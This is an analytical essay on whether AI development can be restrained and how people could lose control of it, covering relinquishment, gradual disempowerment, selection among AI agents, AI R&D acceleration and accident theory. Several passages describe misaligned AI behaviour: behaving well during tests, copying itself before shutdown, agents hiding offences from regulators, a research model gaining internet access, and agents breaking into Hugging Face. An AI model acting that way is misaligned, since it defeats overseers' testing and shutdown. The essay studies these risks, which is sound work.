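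Maas points out that the opposite error is also possible. People remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they abandoned, so there may be many more cases of restraint than anyone has recorded. He is right, but forgotten projects are also the most likely to have been impractical.

Researchers have checked few of the cases in detail. Maas has a preliminary list of about 160 and says many need much more analysis. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates three cases its staff have investigated from a longer list of cases they call only plausible. Some of the unchecked cases are doubtful. Maas's essay includes a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, which Enomoto's evidence contradicts. It also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for "masculine" petrol engines and for touring, although their batteries were heavy and soon ran down.

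AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates benefits of hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars, but concedes that it is unclear who could have collected the money. Approving a Covid vaccine a month sooner might have been worth a fortune to the world but not much to the company that made it. The author considers this the biggest reason to doubt that anybody resisted a strong temptation to pursue these technologies. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they make.

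### AI in 2026

People who want to stop or slow AI may be asking for refusal, where nobody builds the system; delay, where somebody builds it later; or relocation, where somebody builds it elsewhere.

Most of the successful opposition has been to data centres. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a bill to block large data centres until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill. On 18 July 2026 the right-wing group Humans First led a national day of protest. According to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*, the protests targeted 120 construction projects in 37 states. The reporter attended one in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where dozens of protesters chanted that they wanted water, not AI.

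A Gallup poll in March 2026 found that about seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. Someone who worries about water, noise or electricity bills can oppose a local data centre and still use a chatbot every day, so the poll is better evidence that people want data centres built elsewhere than that they want to refuse AI.

A local moratorium on data centres delays construction in one place, but the company can often build somewhere else. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a hundred local bans would still leave plenty of land. Suitable sites are much scarcer, because a large data centre needs a strong connection to the power grid. If enough local governments with the best sites refuse, companies will have to wait longer and pay more. A state ban would have a larger effect than a city's, and a national one would push some projects abroad. None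 of these measures would limit what companies do in the data centres they already have.

PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, calls for a treaty to stop training the most powerful general AI systems worldwide until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. If developers never managed that, the delay would become a refusal. StopAI demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, regards both groups as expressions of genuine public concern rather than as extremists.

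Both demands would work only if most leading developers stopped, and the earlier cases suggest that this depends on how much a cheat could gain and whether others would notice. The possible gain is far larger than with cloning or Concorde. Detection looks more promising, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre, which is hard to hide. Some researchers therefore propose a legal limit on the computation used to train any one model. But AI Impacts warns that inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI model from one that is updating a search engine. They would need access to the computers or their records.

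It also matters whether the technology already exists. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because once a technology exists, people have the designs and can see the benefits. This favours banning the training of more powerful AI models over trying to withdraw those already in use, especially open-weight ones.

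Maas wrote in 2022 that AI lacked several features that had helped people restrain earlier technologies, such as public aversion and a long wait before the first profits. Public aversion has grown since then, at least towards data centres. But profitable uses have multiplied too, which gives many companies a reason to resist a halt.

AI companies can also stop on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company cut training off from the live internet before resuming it. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

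The September pause was a delay, and OpenAI never presented it as anything more. It does count against Ellul's claim that the technological system lacks feedback, because somebody at OpenAI noticed a fault and somebody had the authority to stop the work until the company had dealt with it. But OpenAI was deciding how to train its models safely, not whether to train them. A company can lose eleven days without falling far behind its competitors. Stopping for a year would be much harder, and OpenAI would probably want to know first whether the others would stop too.

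## What these arguments say about losing control of AI

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) proposed relinquishing intelligent robots and parts of genetic engineering and nanotechnology, by which he meant deliberately choosing not to develop them even though they were within reach. He was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems at the time, and some of his alarm came from reading Kaczynski.

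### From Kaczynski to Joy

In the autumn of 1998, Joy met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil looked forward to people merging with robots and living almost for ever, but the book also included a much gloomier passage. Readers learned only on the next page that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called the bombings murderous but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning" of the passage.

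Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people. In his first case, the machines make their own decisions. He expects people to let them decide more and more because the results are better, without intending to hand over power and without the machines seizing it. Eventually, running society becomes too complicated for anyone to take the decisions back, and "turning them off would amount to suicide". In his second case, a small elite keeps control of the large machines. It no longer needs anyone's labour, so everyone else lives at its discretion, and even a kind elite would reduce people to the status of domestic animals.

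Joy showed the passage to friends, including Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Hillis answered Kurzweil's vision of people merging with robots by saying that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That is little comfort if Kaczynski is right, because people in his first case also get used to each step.

Joy's own case rested more on self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot or engineered microbe that copies itself could spread after a single mistake. He thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations. He considered defensive shields but judged them at least as dangerous as the threat, so he proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

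He knew that verification would be hard. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to see trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report their employers. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaty that followed, which the Soviet Union broke from the start. He was wrong about AI in a way that helps his proposal, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre as well as knowledge. Copying a finished open-weight model, however, takes neither.

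*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy published on Extropy.org, called relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the same dangers. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment. He was about as doubtful as Ellul that anyone could stop invention, but he welcomed the direction it was taking.

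### Gradual disempowerment

Kaczynski's first case now has a research literature. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop a much more detailed version of the idea that people could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
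2. They do so partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. AI can replace more and more of that work and thought.
4. Firms and governments that keep people in charge will lose to those that do not.
5. When one of these systems stops serving people, it makes the others worse.
6. So people could permanently lose their influence over all of them.

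The second premise is easiest to see in the economy. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers, who have money mainly because they work. If AI did most of the work, companies would lose much of their reason to make things for people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people are rich but decide very little, from a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

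States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing recruits. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to give them less say. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and Mumford thought automation would eliminate this kind of disobedience. A government with automated police and weapons would have less to fear from soldiers who refuse.

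The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins its believers has tended to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems might sustain such an ideology even with few believers. As a small early example, Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

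Kulveit and colleagues argue that making up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would shift the problem to the state. Citizens would depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

How much this should worry anyone depends on how much of people's present influence comes from being useful. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the state does not need. Few Americans over 75 have a job, but the federal government spends about a third of its budget on pensions and health care that go mostly to the old, who vote in large numbers. Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

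Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes work only because officials count them honestly, judges enforce the result and soldiers accept it, and that the state still needs all of these people. Pensioners also have working children. Nobody has seen a country that needed almost no one's cooperation, so neither Norway nor the oil monarchies can settle the question. These cases do suggest that it would help to have strong institutions before the state stops needing people's cooperation.

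The fourth premise holds only under the conditions Dafoe's argument requires. A bank that insists on a human loan officer may lose business to one that does not, but a law requiring every bank to use human loan officers removes the disadvantage. Governments have no such law above them, so the premise is stronger for armies than for banks.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption may be wrong, because workers who lost their wages would buy less, which could cut the revenue that pays for new models, and they could vote for a halt while they still had the chance. Such a crisis might be very unpleasant, but it would give people a warning that a smooth decline would not.

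### Selection among AI systems

Kaczynski applied natural selection to corporations and states. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies it to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. AI agents meet the usual conditions for selection, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, because companies adapt them to different jobs, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. The effect of selection depends on the number of generations, and software can go through many in the time an animal takes to grow up.

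Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent at the expense of others, regardless of the agent's intent. Suppose one company's agent follows the rule "don't break the law" and another's follows "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and competitors will copy it. Agents that run a power grid or a payment system will also be hard to remove.

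The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, makes it possible to check this reasoning. If z is a trait and w is the number of copies that each individual leaves, the average of z changes in one round by

Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies. The first term measures whether individuals with the trait leave more copies, and the second covers changes that occur during copying. Suppose that a tenth of all agents bend the law, that companies make 10 percent more copies of those than of the others, and that copying is exact. The covariance is 0.009 and w̄ is 1.01, so the law-benders' share rises from 10 to about 10.9 percent in the first round. After 23 rounds it is about half.

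Now suppose that regulators find and withdraw 15 percent of the law-benders in each round. Each law-bender then leaves 0.935 copies for every copy a law-abiding agent leaves, and after 23 rounds the law-benders' share falls to about 2 percent. The same equation gives the opposite result because people have changed which agents spread. Breeders did something similar when they selected dogs for tameness.

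But this works only on agents that regulators can catch. If they mostly catch the clumsy ones, the agents that hide their offences best will survive. Hendrycks notes a related problem with customers, who will buy an agent that merely appears useful. People can direct selection only towards traits they can measure, and honesty is hard to measure in a system that can tell when it is being tested.

The word "selfish" is also too broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop a more intelligent AI that is harder to interpret. Such help reduces human control, but the developers asked for it and could have asked for something else.

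Kaczynski conceded that selection works badly on a population as small as the world's 200 or so states, and there are far fewer developers of leading AI models. Customers have adapted those models into a huge number of agents, and selection could work on them. But most of these agents run on a few underlying models, so a single change by a developer can correct or introduce a fault in very many of them at once.

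### Old premises and new ones

Most of these premises have an older counterpart.

| Claim about AI | Older counterpart | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them (Kulveit and colleagues) | Mumford on the machine made of people, which stops if they refuse | Managers, judges and soldiers may become unnecessary too |
| Those who keep people in charge lose to rivals | Kaczynski on selection for short-term advantage; Dafoe on military and economic rivalry | The technology can take the decisions itself |
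| People come to depend on AI too much to switch it off | Illich on radical monopoly; Kaczynski's first case | People lose the skill of deciding, as well as the alternatives |
| Remedies create further problems | Ellul on the waste-disposal unit | A remedy may make citizens dependent on the state |
| Selection spreads selfish AI agents (Hendrycks) | Kaczynski on self-propagating systems | Copying is fast, cheap and nearly exact |

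The biggest difference is that Ellul's technical system has no goals, so it does not try to stop people from changing course. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues something its developers did not intend, might try to, for example by behaving well during tests or copying itself elsewhere before a shutdown.

Ellul would probably have dismissed the possibility of losing control of AI. *Normativity and Productivism* (Seron and Fynes, 2026) cites his view that a computer cannot be truly intelligent because it has no imagination, dreams, fears or desires. But an AI system can be difficult to stop without feeling desire, just as a chess program blocks its opponent's plans without wanting to win. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not the agents wanted anything.

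The older critics also think that people have already lost control. Seron and Fynes apply Ellul and Illich to AI tools that translate sign languages. They hypothesize that deaf people will drop the regional signs, metaphors and facial grammar that the software handles badly, and that institutions will neglect human interpreters because they assume the software is enough. Seron and Fynes have not measured either effect. If they are right, though, people could lose something important to a tool that works as its makers intended.

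Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, think present institutions serve people fairly well, so people still have a good deal to lose. They are more convincing than Ellul on this point. A company that can halt its own training runs, as OpenAI did in September, has not lost control of them, even if market pressure makes a long halt difficult.

The two groups also disagree about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. A follower of Ellul would see it as one more technique for repairing the effects of another. It may even lead people to hand over decisions faster, because they would trust the systems more.

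An alignment researcher can accept all of that and still defend the work. Brakes are a technique too, and they let people drive faster, but nobody would be safer without them. If companies are going to build powerful AI anyway, a system that accepts correction is much better than one that resists it, and Ellul's approach offers no way of dealing with the second kind. This defense is reasonable, but Kulveit and colleagues, who include AI safety researchers, think it is incomplete, because every system could obey its owner while the economy as a whole moved away from what people need. They propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

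### AI as a normal technology

The main objection to all these arguments comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and left people in charge.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the slow process by which people and organizations change how they work. That last process determines how quickly AI affects society. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Hospitals, courts and banks will be slower still, because their mistakes have serious consequences and regulators watch them.

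Narayanan and Kapoor think people can also control AI from outside the model. Engineers already restrict what a program can access, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to shut it down. As AI does more of the work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what it does. They also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. The history of self-driving cars supports this view. Uber sold its programme in 2020, two years after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, about a year after one dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, overtook both.

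This is a strong objection to Hendrycks's claim that less scrupulous agents will win. It works best where harm is visible and the public can tell which company caused it. It works less well when an agent slightly misleads customers, because that harm is harder to see.

Slow adoption is a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment, which could take decades and still happen. It gives people time to respond, but they also need a reason to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to supervise AI, but in Hendrycks's scenario that supervision is temporary. People check the AI's output carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months or years, and then drop the checks to save money. Whether that happens probably varies by industry. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit after decades of good autopilots because regulators require it, while few people check a calculator's answers.

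The comparison with electricity is also limited because dynamos did not help design better dynamos or reorganize the factories that used them. If AI systems can do both, the delays should shrink, starting in the companies that develop AI.

### Evidence from AI companies

Those companies are now the best place to look. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks on internal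 performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so Lorica thinks it may not carry over to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

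In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that people remained involved, although AI was automating some components. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

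AI can write most of the code without speeding up the whole project very much. If a project takes 100 hours, including 20 hours of coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 82 hours. To halve the total, AI would also have to cut the other 80 hours to 48, by helping to choose experiments, run them and interpret the results. The companies may therefore differ in how much AI does beyond coding, though they also measured progress in different ways.

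Google's position is less clear than it was in October. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports a November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google's AI laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. People can be involved in nearly all of that work, so his claim does not necessarily contradict the 88 percent. But it is hard to see how a major factor could have no significant effect on the overall pace, unless something changed within weeks.

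Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. Both are right to call the extrapolation naive, because one measured change of pace cannot show whether the next will be larger or smaller. It would still be reckless to assume that the acceleration will stop by itself.

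Faster research leaves less time to exercise control, though it is not itself a loss of control. If a new model arrives every six months and testing takes three, the testers have three months to spare, but if models arrive twice as often, they have none. They can use AI to test faster, but then people depend on one AI system to check whether another is safe.

The evidence also shows how competition weakens outside checks. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and say where Anthropic had redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. Outsiders must therefore take much of the most important public estimate on trust. A company can withhold evidence without a bad motive, since publishing everything might help a less careful rival. This is the kind of trap that Alexander describes.

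Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already met the main threshold. Four days later the company said in a securities filing that it had, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. As with OpenAI's pause, the outside check got a warning to people who could act on it, but the company still decided how to respond.

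### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, both said people should stay in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Axios stood by its report.

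All three executives may sincerely oppose surrendering control to AI, but their sincerity is less reassuring than they suppose. In Kaczynski's first case, nobody favours handing over control, but people delegate one decision at a time, each for a good reason. The executives sell the systems to which people delegate.

Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear at the extremes but hard to apply in between. A tax office might use AI to choose which returns to audit, and later to draft assessments, answer appeals and advise ministers on which loopholes to close. Each of these is a task, so AI could come to run the tax system without any minister deciding that it should.

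Ministers could test whether the office can still do the work without AI by requiring it to process a sample of returns that way every year, with staff who know how to judge an appeal themselves. The exercise would cost money and, if the AI worked well, produce worse decisions than usual, so a finance ministry looking for savings would probably propose abolishing it.

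## The integral accident: whether each technology invents its own catastrophe

If every branch of a tax office ran the same AI system, one fault could stop all of them on the same morning. The French writer Paul Virilio (1932–2018) thought modern technology made accidents of this kind more and more likely. He called the extreme case the integral accident, which happens everywhere at once because systems are connected.

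### What Virilio claimed

Virilio published an early version of the idea in 1986, when a new science museum opened at La Villette in Paris. In *The Museum of Accidents* he wrote that inventing the ship meant inventing the shipwreck, just as the locomotive brought derailment and electricity brought electrocution. He wanted a museum that displayed failures, because science museums displayed only successes. He got a temporary version in 2002 with *Unknown Quantity*, an exhibition at the Fondation Cartier in Paris, and returned to the argument in his book *The Original Accident* (2005).

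He conflates three claims: that every technology has its own kind of failure, that the failure reveals what the technology really is, and that connections turn local accidents into worldwide ones.

The claim that every technology has its own kind of failure is true but close to trivial, since nobody could crash a car before there were cars. Real Life's *Inventing the Shipwreck* grants that the point may seem obvious and sensibly treats it as a reason to ask which future accidents people are overlooking. But the claim leaves out the accidents that a new technology ends. Electric light replaced the gas flames that had burned down many theatres, including Vienna's Ringtheater in 1881, where several hundred people died.

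Virilio's claim that failure reveals what a technology is is mostly metaphor. In his foreword to *Unknown Quantity*, he takes from Aristotle the saying that "the accident reveals the substance". For Aristotle, an accident can be a property that a thing happens to have, such as a door's being red, or a chance event. *Algorithmic Catastrophe*, an article on Virilio's idea, explains that he thought technological disasters combined the two meanings. But a door's colour does not reveal what a door is, and engineers learn little about cars from a crash caused by a drunk driver.

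Some accidents expose a hidden weakness. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986 after a rubber seal stiffened in the cold, and Virilio, writing soon afterwards, rightly blamed NASA's complacency. But the explosion revealed more about the managers than about the shuttle, since engineers at the booster manufacturer had argued against the launch the night before because of those seals.

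In a later text, also called *The Museum of Accidents* (2006), Virilio describes the integral accident as a planetary chain reaction that would draw in many smaller incidents and disasters. In *Paul Virilio on the Financial Crisis*, he told Courtois and Guerrin (2008) that accidents had once been local and that Chernobyl had begun an era of global ones. He called the financial crash the perfect integral accident, but added that he did not think the worst was inevitable.

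Virilio offered very little data. He cited a study by Swiss Re as proof that industrial societies had created risk. The insurer had found that people caused 70 percent of the damage from major disasters. One study of insured losses cannot prove his claim, and in most years since then natural catastrophes have cost insurers far more than man-made ones.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow published a much more testable theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and summarized it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. He argues that in some systems small failures will sooner or later combine unexpectedly and leave operators no time to recover.

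Complex interactions and tight coupling together make this possible. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot easily see or predict. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one can upset the other. Coupling is tight when a process cannot be delayed, its steps must follow a fixed order, and it has few spare resources. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take an absent teacher's class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failure even if they cannot stop it.

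Perrow placed systems on a chart according to these two properties. Some of his examples are:

| | Simple ("linear") interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expected normal accidents, which he also called system accidents, in complex and tightly coupled systems. He used "normal" to mean that such accidents were an unavoidable property of the system, even if very rare.

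His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor, stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) records that the valves on the backup water supply were closed.

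Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that it had closed, because the light responded to the electrical signal rather than the valve's position. The operators therefore did not know that cooling water was pouring out.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains why the operators then made things worse. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so they judged it by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling loop. Steam bubbles in the loop were pushing water up into the pressurizer, which made the system look too full while the core was running dry. Following their training, the operators cut back the incoming water. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, about 700 gallons a minute were escaping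 through the valve and more than 100 through another line, while a pump added only 50. Over half the core melted. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident worked out what was wrong, and Perrow thinks this prevented a complete meltdown.

Perrow counts four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled alone. Three of them had happened before, which weakens his argument because it suggests that somebody could have foreseen the combination. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open and the operators had also cut back the water. They found the mistake in about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned his colleagues about it in 1978, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The accident there surprised its operators,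 but it is better evidence that companies fail to pass on warnings than that nobody could have prevented it.

Perrow also excludes most of the famous disasters, including Virilio's favourite examples, from his category of normal accidents. He says that Challenger, Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were all avoidable, because managers, designers or workers made large mistakes.

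### The dispute over reliability

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied organizations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their view, later called high-reliability theory, credits this record to constant training, learning from small errors, and leaders who put safety first.

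The disagreement is partly about who should make decisions. Perrow argues that tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to consult, while complexity requires local control, because only the people on the spot can interpret an unusual reading. He doubts that an organization can have both. But on an aircraft carrier, officers follow a strict hierarchy in routine work, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing on seeing a hazard on deck. Carrier crews seem to combine the two kinds of control, though this is enormously expensive and takes up nearly all their time.

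The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the good safety record to support high-reliability theory, but he found many alarming incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

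Sagan also found that military units often failed to learn from such incidents, because they had reputations and budgets to protect. In later work he argued that backups can themselves cause accidents. For example, designers of the Fermi reactor near Detroit added metal plates as a safety measure, but in 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Sagan's evidence weakens the idea that good management is enough to prevent accidents. But no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, and it is hard to know how reassuring that is. If the risk of one were 1 percent a year, there would still be a 45 percent chance of getting through 80 years without one. If the risk were 5 percent a year, that chance would be under 2 percent. The record therefore makes a high annual risk implausible, but it cannot rule out a lower risk that most people would still find intolerable.

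The same arithmetic shows a gap in Perrow's reasoning. An accident with a fixed yearly chance becomes almost certain over a long enough time, but the chance need not stay fixed. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, the total chance of an accident over all future time is only about 18 percent. The long-run risk therefore depends on whether people can make a system safer faster than they make it bigger and more complicated.

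### Flying

Flying has become much safer, even though Perrow listed aircraft and the air transport system among his complex, tightly coupled systems. The death rate fell roughly fiftyfold, from about five per billion passenger-miles in 1970 to about 0.1 by the late 2010s. At the 1970 rate, the traffic of 2018 would have killed around 27,000 people, but the actual number was about 500. Longer flights explain some of the fall, because most crashes happen near take-off or landing, but deaths per boarding have also fallen by a factor of about 40.

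Perrow acknowledged that commercial flying had become safer than staying at home. In the same article, he predicted that the growth of air travel would guarantee catastrophic accidents every month. The prediction was wrong, at least if a catastrophe means hundreds of deaths, as it does elsewhere in the article. In 2017, no commercial passenger jet had a fatal crash.

Virilio also warned that by designing an airliner for 800 passengers, Airbus had created 800 potential victims. Airlines have flown that aircraft, the A380, since 2007, with no fatal accidents as of 2025.

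Some of this progress fits Perrow's theory. He notes that the jet engine is simpler than the piston engine, and that better separation rules loosened the coupling between aircraft. These changes reduced complexity and tight coupling, the two properties he had identified as dangerous. Airlines also learned from failure. Government investigators study each crash, flight recorders preserve evidence of what happened, and pilots can report their own mistakes with little fear of punishment.

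In an interview that Featherstone quotes in *Speed and Violence*, Virilio said that technology can develop only by analysing accidents and overcoming them. His example was the SOS signal, which he thought engineers had developed after the Titanic sank, although the Titanic's crew sent one as it sank. He never explained how learning from accidents fits with his view that the twenty-first century would bring ever more disasters. A museum of accidents would not help settle the question, because it leaves out the flights that landed safely. Perrow similarly complains that investigators blame whatever conditions they find at a wrecked plant and never check how many safe plants have the same ones.

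The lessons from aviation are limited. A crash kills a few hundred people at most, and airlines make tens of millions of similar flights a year, so engineers have had many survivable failures to learn from. Even so, software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to make it handle like older models pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, and 346 people died in two crashes less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019.

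### The CrowdStrike outage

An update from the American security company CrowdStrike is a better test of Virilio's claim that connections make accidents worldwide than aircraft, which crash one at a time. On 19 July 2024, the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The update was live for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

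CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing value in the company's program, which compared activity on a computer with patterns typical of attacks. A new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every pattern accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, a new pattern required a particular value in field 21. The program tried to read the missing value, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. The tool that checked new patterns had approved this one because it was built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

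By Perrow's standards, this was a preventable accident, although CrowdStrike called it a "confluence" of issues, which makes it sound like a normal accident. The company had also sent the pattern to everyone at once. If it had started with 1 percent of those machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Staged releases were already common in the software industry, and CrowdStrike introduced them for these updates afterwards.

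The CrowdStrike outage was also smaller than its reputation suggests. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, reported its scale from Microsoft's figures. Muffett, in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, points out that the Internet Worm of 1988 hit up to 10 percent of connected machines, or 6,000 out of 60,000. The older and much smaller network therefore had the worse accident in relative terms. However, the share of machines hit is a poor measure of harm. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) attributes the broad effects to the number of CrowdStrike customers that run critical services.

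The outage happened almost everywhere at once, as Virilio predicted, but mostly without a chain reaction. Each computer crashed because it had received the same file, and it would have crashed even if every other computer had been fine. In the financial crisis of 2008, by contrast, one bank's losses weakened the next. Staged updates and a variety of suppliers protect against a shared fault, while reserves and ways to cut connections protect against a chain reaction. Delta Air Lines had both problems. After its computers crashed, its crew-scheduling system could not catch up, so it cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main rivals recovered much sooner.

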